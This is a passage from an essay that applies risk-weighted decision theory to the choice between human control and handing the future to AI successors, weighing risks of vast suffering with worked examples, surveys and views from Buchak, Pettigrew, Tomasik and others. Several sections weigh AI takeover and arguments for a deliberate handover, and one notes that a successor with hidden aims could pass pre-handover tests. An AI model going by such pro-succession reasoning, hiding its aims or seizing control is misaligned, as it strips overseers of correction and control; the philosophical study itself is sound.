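Without the danger, AI succession scores r(0.8) × 100. Since r(0.8) = (0.8 + 0.64)/2 = 0.72, its score is 72, just below the certain 73 from human control. With a 50% chance of −100 under both options, human control scores −100 + r(0.5) × 173, which is −35.1 because r(0.5) = 0.375. AI succession scores −100 + r(0.5) × 100 + r(0.4) × 100, which is −34.5 because r(0.4) = 0.28. AI succession scores higher once the shared chance of −100 is above two in nine, or about 22%.

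The reversal happens because this chooser is less cautious about small probabilities. For very small x, x² is negligible, so r(x) is close to x/2, and halving every probability makes almost no difference to a comparison. The shared danger reduces the chance of a good future under human control from 100% to 50%, and the chance of a great one under AI succession from 80% to 40%. Without the danger, the weight on the great future is 0.72 times the weight on the good one. With it, the ratio is 0.28 to 0.375, or about 0.747. The great future is worth 100/73 as much as the good one, so the chooser prefers AI succession when the ratio is above 0.73, which happens only with the shared danger.

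Psychologists and economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect. People who prefer a safer prize often switch to a larger, riskier one when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Prelec recounts in *The Probability Weighting Function* how Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained the effect in 1979 by letting decision weights depend non-linearly on probability. A shared chance of suffering shrinks the chances of every better future by the same factor, so people who show the effect in lotteries could show it here too.

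A shared danger can push one risk-avoidant person towards the riskier future and another towards the safer one. For example, a risk function that rises at a rate of 0.1 up to a probability of one half and at a rate of 1.9 above it is also convex. Someone with this function prefers an 80% chance of 100, which scores 62, to a certain 60. If both options carry the same 30% chance of −100, this person prefers the option with 60, which now scores −31.2 compared with −40.6 for the other.

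With r(x) = (x + x²)/2, a small shared danger changes the ranking of the two futures only if they were nearly tied without it. A shared 1% chance of suffering can reverse the ranking only if the certain future is worth between 72 and 72.04. A shared 10% chance extends the range to about 72.4.

Power functions are the only risk functions that rule out such reversals. Suppose a chooser must pick between u for certain and a probability p of v, with 0 otherwise. If both options also carry the same chance, 1 − q, of an outcome worse than 0, the chooser compares r(q) × u with r(qp) × v. The ranking stays the same at every q, for every pair of prizes, only if r(qp) always equals r(q) × r(p). The only continuous, strictly increasing functions with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1 that meet this condition are r(x) = x^k, where k > 0.

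Expected utility theory has a broader requirement, the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two options with the same chance of the same third outcome never changes which is preferred. In *Parametric Weighting Functions*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2006) break this axiom into separate conditions and use them to characterise power, exponential and some other weighting functions. A person with a power weighting function satisfies the axiom when the shared outcome is the worst one but can violate it for other outcomes.

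### Shared chances of better outcomes

That qualification matters because human control and AI succession share the risk of an empty future as well as the risk of suffering. An asteroid or a pandemic could leave the future empty whoever is in charge. If a suffering-filled future is also possible, the empty future is no longer the worst outcome, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

In the Allais choices, changing an outcome that both gambles share can reverse a preference. Most people take the safer gamble when the 89 shared tickets pay $1 million and the riskier one when those tickets pay nothing.

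The same thing can happen with succession. Suppose a suffering-filled future has no chance of occurring under human control and an 8% chance under AI succession. AI succession then scores 17.5 and human control 16.2, so someone with r(x) = x² narrowly prefers AI succession. Now add a 10% chance that a natural disaster leaves an empty future under either option. Human control then scores 13.1 and AI succession 12.7, so the preference reverses.

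The disaster reduces the weight of the modest and great futures by 19%, since 0.9² is 0.81, but reduces the weight of the suffering-filled future by only about 10%, from 0.154 to 0.139. AI succession loses more because it depends more on its chance of a great future. Expected utility also falls, but its ranking of the options stays the same at any level of shared risk, because every term shrinks by the same proportion (10% here).

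Critics of REU can fairly ask why the chance of an asteroid that neither option affects should decide who governs the future. Buchak would answer that people care about their whole set of prospects, and that a gamble is less acceptable when the future already has more ways to go wrong. Either way, anyone who applies the rule to AI succession must include the risks that the two options share. Omitting a shared risk is sure to leave the ranking unchanged only if the risk is of the worst outcome and the risk function is a power function.

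### If the larger danger is on the human side

Caution can also favor AI succession, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is called human. If the two lotteries are swapped, human control has the 60% chance of a great future and a 10% chance of suffering, while AI succession has mostly modest results and no chance of suffering. Expected utility then favors human control, but a cautious person with r(x) = x² prefers AI succession, 16.2 to 12.4.

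Some people think vast suffering is more likely under human control than under AI control. Whether they are right is a question about humans and AI systems, separate from how to weigh risk. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics would be less likely than humans to make a catastrophic moral error. One such error would be the mistreatment of other minds that worries Pettigrew, so humans could cause vast suffering even if they treated one another well.

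Bentham's Bulldog also expects much more from a good handover than from continued human control. The essay compares an optimal world that follows the correct moral values, a world that follows a compromise between reasonable moral views, and an unguided world, which the author expects if humans stay in charge. The author guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world.

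These guesses imply a limit on how much risk of a suffering-filled future a cautious person should accept in a handover to AI. Suppose the optimal world is worth 100, the compromise 10 and the unguided world 1, the highest values the guesses allow for the last two. Suppose also that human control certainly leads to the unguided world, while a handover leads to either the compromise or a suffering-filled future worth −100. Someone with r(x) = x² should then prefer the handover only if the chance of suffering is below 4.2%. If the handover could lead to the optimal world instead of the compromise, the limit rises to 28.9%. A risk-neutral person would accept up to 8.2% for the compromise and 49.5% for the optimal world.

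So if the likely gain is only a compromise world, even someone who expects humans to waste nearly all the value of the future needs strong evidence that the successors won't cause vast suffering. The essay's conditions for a handover include such evidence. There should be signs that AI systems aren't hiding other aims, for example from consistently friendly behaviour when they have important opportunities to misbehave, or from close study of their internal workings. The systems should also be coherent and intelligent enough, stay willing to revise their values, and prove themselves on low-stakes decisions.

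The original two-lottery model shows how much such testing could achieve. Suppose again that AI succession has a 10% chance of a suffering-filled future, that human control has no such chance, and that r(x) = x². A test before the handover passes every safe successor and catches some share of the dangerous ones. If it catches a dangerous successor, humans stay in control and face the human-control lottery.

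| Share of dangerous successors caught | REU of testing, then handing over if the successors pass |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 |
| 17% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 23.8 |
| All | 35.8 |

Keeping human control scores 16.2, so a test that catches about 17% of the dangerous successors is enough to cancel the case against succession. Such a weak test is enough because succession without it scores only slightly lower, at 12.4. This result assumes that the 10% figure is right and that everyone knows how well the test works. A successor with hidden aims has a reason to pass, so the test may miss the dangerous ones in particular. If developers overestimate the test, they may hand over control when a cautious person would have kept it.

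### Worst cases without a floor

Setting the model's worst outcome at −100 is convenient because REU starts with the worst outcome and adds the improvements, but nobody knows how bad the worst possible future is. Hayden Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the evidence supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future that has no expected value. One of his comparisons is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has extreme values that are so much more likely that the average of repeated draws never settles down. He proposes a method that extends expected value theory to such cases and preserves the case for longtermism, and he also offers an argument for risk aversion.

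A power function with k above 1 gives a Cauchy distribution a score of minus infinity, however far above zero the distribution's centre is. For large t, the chance of a future at least t units above zero is roughly proportional to 1/t, and so is the chance of one at least t units below. When k is 2, the chance of a future above zero is squared, so the weights of better and better futures shrink fast enough for their total contribution to be finite. The weight of a future at least t units below zero is about twice its probability, so the contributions of worse and worse futures add up without limit.

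If human control and AI succession both had values spread out in this way, both would score minus infinity, and an empty future would rank above them. REU would no longer rank either one above the other, even if suffering were far more likely under one of them. To compare them, a cautious person would need either a lower limit on how bad a future can be or a different rule that works without such a limit.

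## How likely is vast suffering under human control and under AI succession?

The scores so far are based on invented probabilities of a future with vast suffering. Estimating these probabilities would require knowing how such a future could come about under human control and under AI succession, and how likely each route is.

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, groups the routes to vast suffering by cause. People or machines can cause it as a by-product of pursuing other goals, or agents can inflict it on purpose. It can also occur in nature, as it does among wild animals on Earth. Baumann worries least about natural suffering, partly because nobody has found life beyond Earth. Natural suffering also matters least to the choice between human control and AI succession, since suffering on distant planets would exist whoever governed Earth. Baumann describes his examples as informed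 guesses and warns that unforeseen routes may matter more, just as medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, describes them in its 2017 talk *S-risks* as roughly as severe as factory farming but much larger in scope. Baumann doesn't count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because it isn't large enough.

### Suffering that humans could cause

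Factory farming shows how suffering can grow without anyone wanting it. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* points out that the Industrial Revolution greatly sped up economic growth but also led to the suffering of billions of farmed animals. People who settled other planets might take farms with them, or spread wildlife for its own sake. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) counts spreading wildlife as a danger because most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. But he doubts it will matter much, since making a planet habitable would take thousands of years and he expects digital intelligence to arrive well before then.

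AI systems don't eat meat, and they would have little reason to seed planets with animals unless they had picked up a human love of nature. They might also lack the sympathy that could one day lead humans to stop farming animals. Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to preventing suffering, attributes human empathy partly to parenting, which would have played no part in the origins of most AIs.

The same neglect could do more harm to digital minds, which are computer systems with experiences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a form of digital slavery in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, explains that their numbers could rise quickly because software is fast to copy. Electronic circuits also run so much faster than brains that a digital mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

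People might not notice if AIs suffer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant risk connected with AI consciousness, and the danger includes cases where AI is conscious but people believe it isn't. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. Most of the questions assumed that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040. The median expert thought digital minds could match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Most expected the public to underestimate that capacity. The median estimate of the share of digital minds that humans would have created intentionally after ten years was 37%, so many experts thought most of these minds would be created unintentionally.

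Commercial pressure could make suffering among digital minds more or less likely. Developers who care only about usefulness may build minds that are chronically unhappy, and training itself may hurt. But some of the experts thought that contented systems might be more productive and easier to sell, and that digital minds might be able to change themselves or ask for changes. Under AI succession, the treatment of digital workers would depend heavily on whether the systems in charge had experiences of their own. Systems that could suffer would at least have a reason to recognise suffering in similar minds, while systems that felt nothing might overlook it as easily as humans do.

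Lasting tyranny, such as Pettigrew's oligarchy, could also produce vast suffering. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the loyalty of the people who carried out their orders. Tomasik observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a computer in power could reprogram its servants to want to obey, which no human king could do. A human dictator with AI servants would have much the same advantage, so tyranny could become permanent under human control as well as under AI succession.

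In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 5% chance that five or more of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected higher numbers argued that fast AI progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. But most people in an authoritarian state may still have lives worth living, so the 5% isn't an estimate of the chance of anything like Pettigrew's oligarchy.

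The likelihood of vast suffering also depends on who holds power. Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* suggests that anyone willing to seize control of the world would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Davidson adds that a secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people. An AI that seized power would also be worse than average, but the seizure would show that its training had failed to make it cooperative and controllable, which is only moderate evidence that it had bad values.

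Humans also hurt others because they enjoy it or want revenge. Baumann thinks sadists will be rare, but technology could multiply the harm that each one does. Crowds watched gladiators fight, and today's violent video games have no victims only because the characters feel nothing. War feeds hatred, which makes these motives worse. Torres argues that settling space would lead to conflict on a huge scale. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that s-risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but that Torres's picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed. Tomasik expects humans to be both kinder and crueller than most AIs, so AI succession would remove some of the worst motives along with some of the best.

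### Suffering under AI rule

AI systems could cause suffering deliberately without hating anyone. If two of them are in conflict and one cares about conscious beings, the other can threaten to torment such beings unless it gets its way. The threat works only if it is credible, so an agent may carry out some of its threats to make others believable. Baumann lists such threats among the ways a war could escalate. They work best against an opponent with good values, because an AI that doesn't care what anyone feels has no reason to give in. Handing control to kind successors therefore wouldn't remove this danger if they shared the universe with unkind ones.

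Human governments could face the same threats. Davidson thinks AI systems would handle them better because they would be more competent and avoid very damaging mistakes, but accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do as well. A single AI with no rivals would have nobody to threaten.

Preparing for conflict could itself cause suffering. Tomasik imagines AIs that plan by simulating many possible battles in such detail that the simulated soldiers are conscious. Training AIs might also cause suffering. Animals evolved to learn partly through pain, so Baumann suggests that negative reward signals may make learning more efficient, and sufficiently advanced learners may be able to suffer. An AI might also run experiments on simulated people to predict how others will behave. Human researchers could do all of this too. They would have more sympathy for their subjects, but Tomasik thinks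 their projects might need more conscious processes, because human values are more varied than those of an AI whose only goal is to make one product.

An AI ruler with simple goals may create few minds that can suffer. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who says human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention. A superintelligence that had mastered nearly everything might therefore work without consciousness. Tomasik finds this fairly plausible for routine production, though he expects such an AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to science and planning.

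AI values that narrowly miss good ones may be more dangerous than entirely alien ones. Suppose the designers want an AI to create huge numbers of happy simulated people. The AI saves computing power by leaving out details, and the people it creates have mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. Tomasik puts the chance of this near zero for an AI with random goals, because such an AI would have no reason to create anything like a person. He also thinks it is lower where humans stay in control, because they could notice the problem and fix it. The danger may be greatest when safety work has given an AI roughly human values but has not kept it correctable.

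This is a problem for anyone who hopes for the kind of succession that Shiller defends. That succession aims at conscious, happy minds, so a small failure could produce conscious minds that suffer. A small failure is less likely to cause vast suffering if the aim is to hand over to machines without conscious experience.

Successors might also treat one another badly. AI rulers would need workers, and the reasons for expecting humans to neglect digital minds mostly apply to AI employers too. Tomasik suggests that a helper robot could switch off its physical pain to fight better and still feel anguish if it failed at its task. Later successors may differ from the first ones. Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI with no rivals on Earth might fear competition from extraterrestrials and hurry to build more powerful successors whose goals it couldn't fully check. Tests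 of the first generation, which Bentham's Bulldog makes a condition of any handover, would then be weak evidence of how a much later generation would behave. Human values also change over generations, but each generation so far has inherited much the same capacity for sympathy.

### Would an indifferent AI cause less suffering?

In a popular picture, a rogue AI kills all biological life, mines the galaxy for raw materials and so puts an end to suffering along with happiness. Tomasik thinks this is too simple, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would also do science and create digital minds. He illustrates the comparison with scores that he calls "made-up", in arbitrary units, for a typical rogue AI and for a "human-inspired" AI that pursues human values:

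| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering processes inside workers and subsystems | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no entry |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no entry | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | no entry | −15 |
| Wild nature, real and simulated | no entry | −3.2 |
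| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no entry | +50 |

Tomasik doesn't add up the columns. They come to −210 for the rogue AI and −228.2 for the human-inspired one, a tiny gap compared with the uncertainty in the entries. If the simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would score better. Without the last two rows, which are the most speculative, the rogue AI scores much better, at −110 compared with −208.2. Tomasik says that the analysis has huge error bars and that considerations he hasn't mentioned could outweigh everything in it.

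The scores also leave out happiness. The largest source of suffering in the human-inspired column is simulations that people would run because they valued them, and Tomasik doesn't expect most of these to contain intense suffering. Such a civilisation could contain far more happiness than suffering. A rogue AI might cause slightly less suffering but almost no happiness, which would make its future worse than an empty one. So even if every number in the table is right, the table doesn't show which option is more likely to lead to a future worse than an empty one. People who think happiness can't make up for suffering can use it more directly.

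A column can also cover both human control and AI succession. A human-inspired AI could serve people who are still in charge, or it could rule after people hand over control to AIs with human values.

Davidson comes closer to a verdict and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because humans are more likely to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson connects with s-risks. Davidson also sees a reason for doubt, which is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less training in kindness, and such systems might waste most of the future on things of no value to humans. That future would be empty or modest, which would count against AI succession but wouldn't make vast suffering more likely.

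The comparison is also narrower than the choice between human control and AI succession. A small group seizing the world is one form of human control, and probably a much worse one than a future in which many people share power. Some people also dispute the narrower claim. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a former researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that people there often discussed the question, and that several concluded human takeover was probably better in expectation.

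Others expect human futures to go well on the whole. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that most of the bad value we should expect comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, and that uncontrolled AI may do worse than humans or their descendants would. This argument also weakens the case for keeping humans in charge so that they can decide later, because if the worst futures are those in which bad agents have taken over, nobody with good intentions will be there to decide. Tomasik also finds that case weak, but his reason is that he expects future humans often to choose wrongly.

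*The Future Might Not Be So Great* collects arguments for and against expecting the future to be good, and suggests that longtermists should worry less about whether there will be people and more about how well future beings will live. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that space settlement by humans or by misaligned AI could cause vast suffering, and that people often underestimate both risks.

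Human extinction might not leave the future empty, because extraterrestrials or an AI that outlived its makers might settle the space that humans left. Tomasik supposes that settlement by compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens, and that there is a 50% chance that human values lose control to something as bad as the aliens. The expected suffering from Earth's own expansion is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75 of what the aliens would cause. Preventing that expansion therefore reduces expected suffering unless the chance that aliens would come instead is above 75%, and Tomasik thinks a chance that high would be hard to justify.

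### What the numbers measure

Several surveys offer some evidence about the size of these dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quote answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the opinions of attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk.

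| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, given AI that beats humans at every task | 38% gave at least 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
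| 52 experts, early 2025 | Net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive) | Median 5, mean 4.4; 20% expected it to be negative |

None of these answers is a probability of a future full of suffering, and no expert survey appears to have asked for one. The questions about extinction and disempowerment group together an empty future, a comfortable life under AI rule and endless torment. Disempowerment by AI is AI succession, so these figures are closer to estimates of how likely an unwanted succession is than of how bad succession would be. Some safety leaders noticed the ambiguity. One wrote that disempowerment may not mean that the future is bad, and another didn't count a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values.

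More specific guesses also leave out how survivors would fare, which is what matters for s-risk. In the discussion below the survey, a commenter quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that an AI takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. This implies that some people would survive about 75% of takeovers, but the estimate doesn't cover whether they would live in comfort or misery.

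The answers also depend on who is asked. People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already think the risk is large, as the summit's organisers acknowledge. The audience at the Harvard event gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the mean for the AI researchers, who answered almost the same question.

Caviola and Saad's question about welfare comes closest to what is needed, but the 20% is the share of experts who expected digital minds to fare badly overall, not the probability that they will. An expert who expects a good outcome might still see a one-in-three chance of a terrible one, and their answer wouldn't show it. The question covers ten years, leaves out humans and animals, and doesn't separate worlds under human control from worlds under AI control. Caviola and Saad think their sample probably contains too many people who regard digital minds as especially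 important, and they leave the probability of a catastrophe for digital minds to future work.

Seventy-three per cent of the safety leaders wanted more effort on preventing humans from using AI to take over, while on average they leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. This is a judgement about where extra effort is most useful, so it doesn't show that they think human tyranny is more likely or worse. One critic in the discussion pointed out that many participants had read memos promoting this priority.

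Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that, if humans or their descendants settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. But he counts only suffering, so a galaxy with a trillion happy people and a million miserable ones would count as a case of this. In an online discussion of this figure, guesses at the chance that suffering would also outweigh happiness included 1% and slightly under 50%. In the previous section's two-lottery model, human control is better than an empty future under every risk function considered if the chance is 1%, and worse under all of them if it is slightly under 50%.

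### Which danger is larger?

Cruelty seems more likely under human control and indifference more likely under AI succession, while near misses are most dangerous around the handover itself. Which regime has the larger chance of a suffering-filled future depends on how likely these routes are and how much happiness would accompany the suffering, and the evidence doesn't support a claim either way. Leaving the danger out of the comparison doesn't avoid the problem, because for someone whose risk function is a power function, this has the same effect as assuming the danger is equally likely under both.

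The mere possibility of extreme suffering doesn't settle whether human control or AI succession is riskier. Beckers, in *AAAI*, observes that some people think the possibility that AI will cause extreme human suffering is reason enough for serious concern, even if it is very unlikely, and that others say the same about humans making AIs suffer. Beckers thinks both concerns rest on questionable philosophy. Someone who accepted both would still have one reason to favour human control and one reason to oppose it.

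Small probabilities still affect the result, because the largest estimates dominate when people average over their uncertainty. Someone who is 90% sure that a suffering-filled future is impossible, and gives the other 10% to an estimate of one in a million, should, if neutral about ambiguity, act on a chance of one in ten million, the figure Pettigrew assumed. Experts disagree by much more than this even about extinction, which is far easier to define. According to another comment on the safety leaders' survey, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from domain experts and forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven answers of exactly zero.

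On Pettigrew's scale, differences far too small for any survey to detect can settle the choice, as they did for his donor. A better chance of a great future can make up for a slightly higher chance of vast suffering, but how much better it has to be depends on how likely a great future was to begin with. Suppose that the great future is as good as the suffering-filled one is bad, that everything between them is worth close to nothing, and that vast suffering is unlikely. A very small rise in the chance of suffering then needs a rise in the chance of a great future that is 1/pᵏ⁻¹ times as large, where p is the present chance of a great future:

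| Present chance of a great future | Rise needed if k = 1 | Rise needed if k = 1.5 | Rise needed if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 time as large | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1% | 1 time as large | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 time as large | 316 times | 100,000 times |

Therefore, a cautious person who thinks a great future is fairly likely can still accept a little more danger in return for better prospects. If they think a great future is very unlikely, they have to choose almost entirely by whether human control or AI succession is less likely to end in vast suffering, and there are no reliable estimates for that comparison.

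## Whose attitude to risk should govern a choice about future beings?

In the two-lottery model, the chance of a suffering-filled future is 10% under AI succession and zero under human control. Someone with r(x) = x¹·⁵ prefers AI succession, while someone with r(x) = x² prefers human control, and neither is irrational on Buchak's theory. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes the same split among total utilitarians, who could share all their values and beliefs and still disagree about whether human survival is worth working for.

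People who disagree about risk don't need to settle the disagreement when choosing between music school and law school, because each lives with their own decision. A choice about AI succession mostly affects beings who don't exist yet. It isn't obvious that a decision-maker who happens to enjoy risk may take that risk for them, or that a timid one may deny them a great future.

### Heat or ice

Buchak starts with a case in which an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder. You think a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely causes. You can apply heat or ice, and you don't know how he feels about risk.

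| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief | Intense pain |
| Ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

Either choice would be reasonable for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should use ice on his. If you used heat, people could criticise you even if the injury turned out to be a spasm and he would have chosen heat himself. But if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be the sensible choice for anyone.

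She generalises from this to her Risk Principle, under which someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it. Otherwise they should use the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable, which on her tentative limit means a k of about 2.6.

According to Buchak, tastes work differently from attitudes to risk. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, you may pick either, and learning that most people like chocolate is reason enough to buy chocolate. But learning that most people would risk the heat isn't reason enough to use it if you know that a sizeable minority would refuse.

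Buchak explains the difference by how you would justify your choice to the person afterwards. Suppose you used ice and the injury was a spasm. If he asks why he is still in moderate pain, it is a decent answer that heat would have been agony if he had pulled a muscle. But if you used heat and he had pulled a muscle, it sounds irresponsible to reply that heat would have worked well on a spasm. So a person who ends up in a worse outcome has a stronger complaint and needs a stronger justification. People in good outcomes are still owed some justification if they could have done better, which is why she doesn't default to considering only the worst case.

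If only people who come to exist can complain, then on this way of thinking complaints count against every future that contains misery and hardly at all against an empty one, whatever anyone's attitude to risk. Someone in a suffering-filled future has as strong a complaint as anyone could have. But if humanity ends quietly, the people who would have enjoyed a great future never exist to complain of missing it. Buchak avoids this problem in the paper by assuming a fixed population.

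### Policies for people not yet born

Buchak applies the principle to future people in her 2019 paper on climate change. An industrious policy allows any level of carbon emissions, and a precautionary policy limits them. She gives each a simplified set of outcomes:

| Policy | Chance of a 6-degree rise | Utility of the rise for present people | Utility of the rise for future people | Utility for everyone without it |
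|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% | −1,000 | −10,000 | 500 |
| Precautionary | 1% | −1,000 | −10,000 | 0 |

For a future person, the industrious policy has an expected utility of −25 and the precautionary policy −100, so one who maximises expected utility would want the industrious policy. With r(x) = x²·⁵, Buchak's example of a risk-avoidant attitude, the industrious policy scores about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, so the precautionary policy is much better. It is better for a future person whenever the exponent k is above about 1.18. Present people, who lose much less in a disaster, would want the industrious policy at every k below about 9.8.

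So the decision depends on future people's attitudes to risk, and nobody can ask them. Buchak considers using present people's attitudes as a guide. A small group can decide for a larger one if the larger group has authorised it, as voters authorise a government, or if the small group is representative of the larger one, as a good polling sample is. Future people have authorised nobody, and she sees no good reason to think their attitudes will resemble ours, so the default applies to them.

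She claims only that future people, who are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake, must count for at least as much, not that one cautious person can veto a policy for everyone. From this claim she derives the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle: if the largest effects of a decision fall on a large group of future individuals, we should choose very cautiously, giving worse outcomes proportionally much more weight than better ones.

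AI succession seems to be this kind of decision. However, Buchak has in mind people who live within the next 200 years or so, and she assumes that there will be future people whichever policy we choose. A choice between human control, AI succession and an empty future is partly a choice about who will exist.

Buchak's formal definition of the default also bears on Pettigrew's donor. She defines it as the function that gives each probability the lowest weight that any reasonable function gives it. The functions x²·⁶ and x/(5 − 4x) both sit at her limit of reasonable caution, yet they rank his two charities in opposite orders. If both are reasonable, the default follows x²·⁶ for a tiny chance of a great future, to which it gives almost no weight, and x/(5 − 4x) for the near-certainty of avoiding a suffering-filled one. The Quiet End Foundation then beats the status quo by about 46 million units,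 nearly twice its lead under x²·⁶ alone. But Buchak tentatively assumes that a default built in this way is convex, and this one isn't, because its slope drops suddenly near a probability of one half.

### The roped hikers

Pettigrew starts with eight hikers climbing a snowy mountain, roped together. The leader reaches a stretch that is dangerous to climb and almost impossible to retreat from. If she falls there, she will pull everyone down and they will be badly injured. The weather is changing, so she has no time to consult the others. She knows that all eight value the summit equally, dread injury equally and agree on the odds. Three of them are cautious enough to want to turn back, and the other five would go on.

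Pettigrew thinks the person choosing for the group in his example should turn back, although the majority would continue. He concludes that when a choice could seriously harm people whose attitudes to risk differ, the more cautious attitudes should get extra weight.

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle goes too far. If you know that someone likes risk but not how much, the principle tells you to treat them as extremely cautious, which you know they aren't. He also objects to how it handles strong but inconclusive evidence. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a gamble, the principle forbids you to take it for them. Pettigrew argues that even if they would have refused, they would disagree with your choice but couldn't fault you for it.

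Groups raise a similar difficulty. A government can be justified in building nuclear power stations even though a reasonable person can be cautious enough to reject nuclear power. Pettigrew also thinks no special caution is necessary if nothing bad can happen. For example, he could permissibly take a cautious friend to Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, instead of Budapest, which will certainly be very good.

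His revised principle applies only to choices that might harm the people affected, and it has three parts:

- For one person whose attitude you don't know, combine the attitudes they might have according to how likely each is, and then give the cautious ones more weight than the evidence alone would.
- For a group, combine the members' attitudes and give the more cautious members more weight.
- If you don't know who the group will be, do this for each possible group, then combine the results in the same way.

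Pettigrew leaves open how to combine attitudes, but he suggests a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. To apply this to the hikers with invented numbers, suppose the summit is worth 100, a bad fall 0 and turning back 72, and climbing on has an 80% chance of reaching the summit and a 20% chance of a bad fall. Climbing on is then worth 80 to the five hikers who maximise expected utility and 64 to the three with r(x) = x². A plain average gives 74, which is more than 72, so the leader should climb on. If each cautious hiker counts double, the average is 71.3 and she should turn back.

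The cautious hikers have no veto. If turning back were worth only 70, the leader should climb on even with the double weights, though all three would object.

### Caution for people who aren't cautious

Pettigrew addressed his first argument to cautious donors, who could act on their own attitude to risk. His revised principle is meant to apply to everyone. He cites evidence that most people are risk-averse and expects this to continue, so whichever population comes to exist will probably include many cautious people. Even a donor who loves risk would have to choose cautiously on their behalf, perhaps cautiously enough to support the Quiet End Foundation. In the 2022 paper he says only that he hopes to have made this plausible, but in the abstract of the published version he argues that morality requires a risk-averse decision rule.

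His own suggestion for combining attitudes undermines this step. REU is built from a sum of decision weights, so averaging people's risk functions has the same effect as averaging the scores that those functions produce. On his figures, a donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the score by about a billion units for someone who maximises expected utility. For someone with r(x) = x¹·⁵, it lowers the score by only about 9 million. The average therefore favours the Happy Future Fund even if expected utility maximisers have very little of the weight:

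| Risk function of everyone else | Weight on expected utility maximisers that is enough to favour the Happy Future Fund |
|---|---|
| x¹·⁵ | 0.9% |
| x² | 1.8% |
| x²·⁶ | 2.3% |

A few people who like risk have an even larger effect. If everyone else is at Buchak's limit, giving about 1/6,700 of the weight to people with r(x) = √x is enough to defeat the argument. The argument could survive through extra weight for cautious people only if almost none were left for anyone else, which would come close to the veto that Pettigrew rejects in Buchak's view.

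Averaging the exponents instead gives a different answer. Half the weight on x and half on x² then gives x¹·⁵, and because this exponent is above the tipping point of about 1.41, the Quiet End Foundation wins. We can't use the hikers' case to decide which method is right, because it contains no tiny chances of enormous benefits.

The two-lottery model of AI succession involves larger probabilities, so a plain average of risk functions is less lopsided. Suppose some people maximise expected utility and the rest have r(x) = x². With a 10% danger under AI and none under human control, the average favours human control only if the cautious group has more than 72% of the weight. If each cautious person counts double, they need to be about 57% of the population. Giving caution extra weight when choosing for others can therefore decide the choice, provided that most of those others are cautious.

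Combining attitudes to risk and then applying the result to the total value of the world is also contested. Mogensen argues that it can override what every affected person wants.
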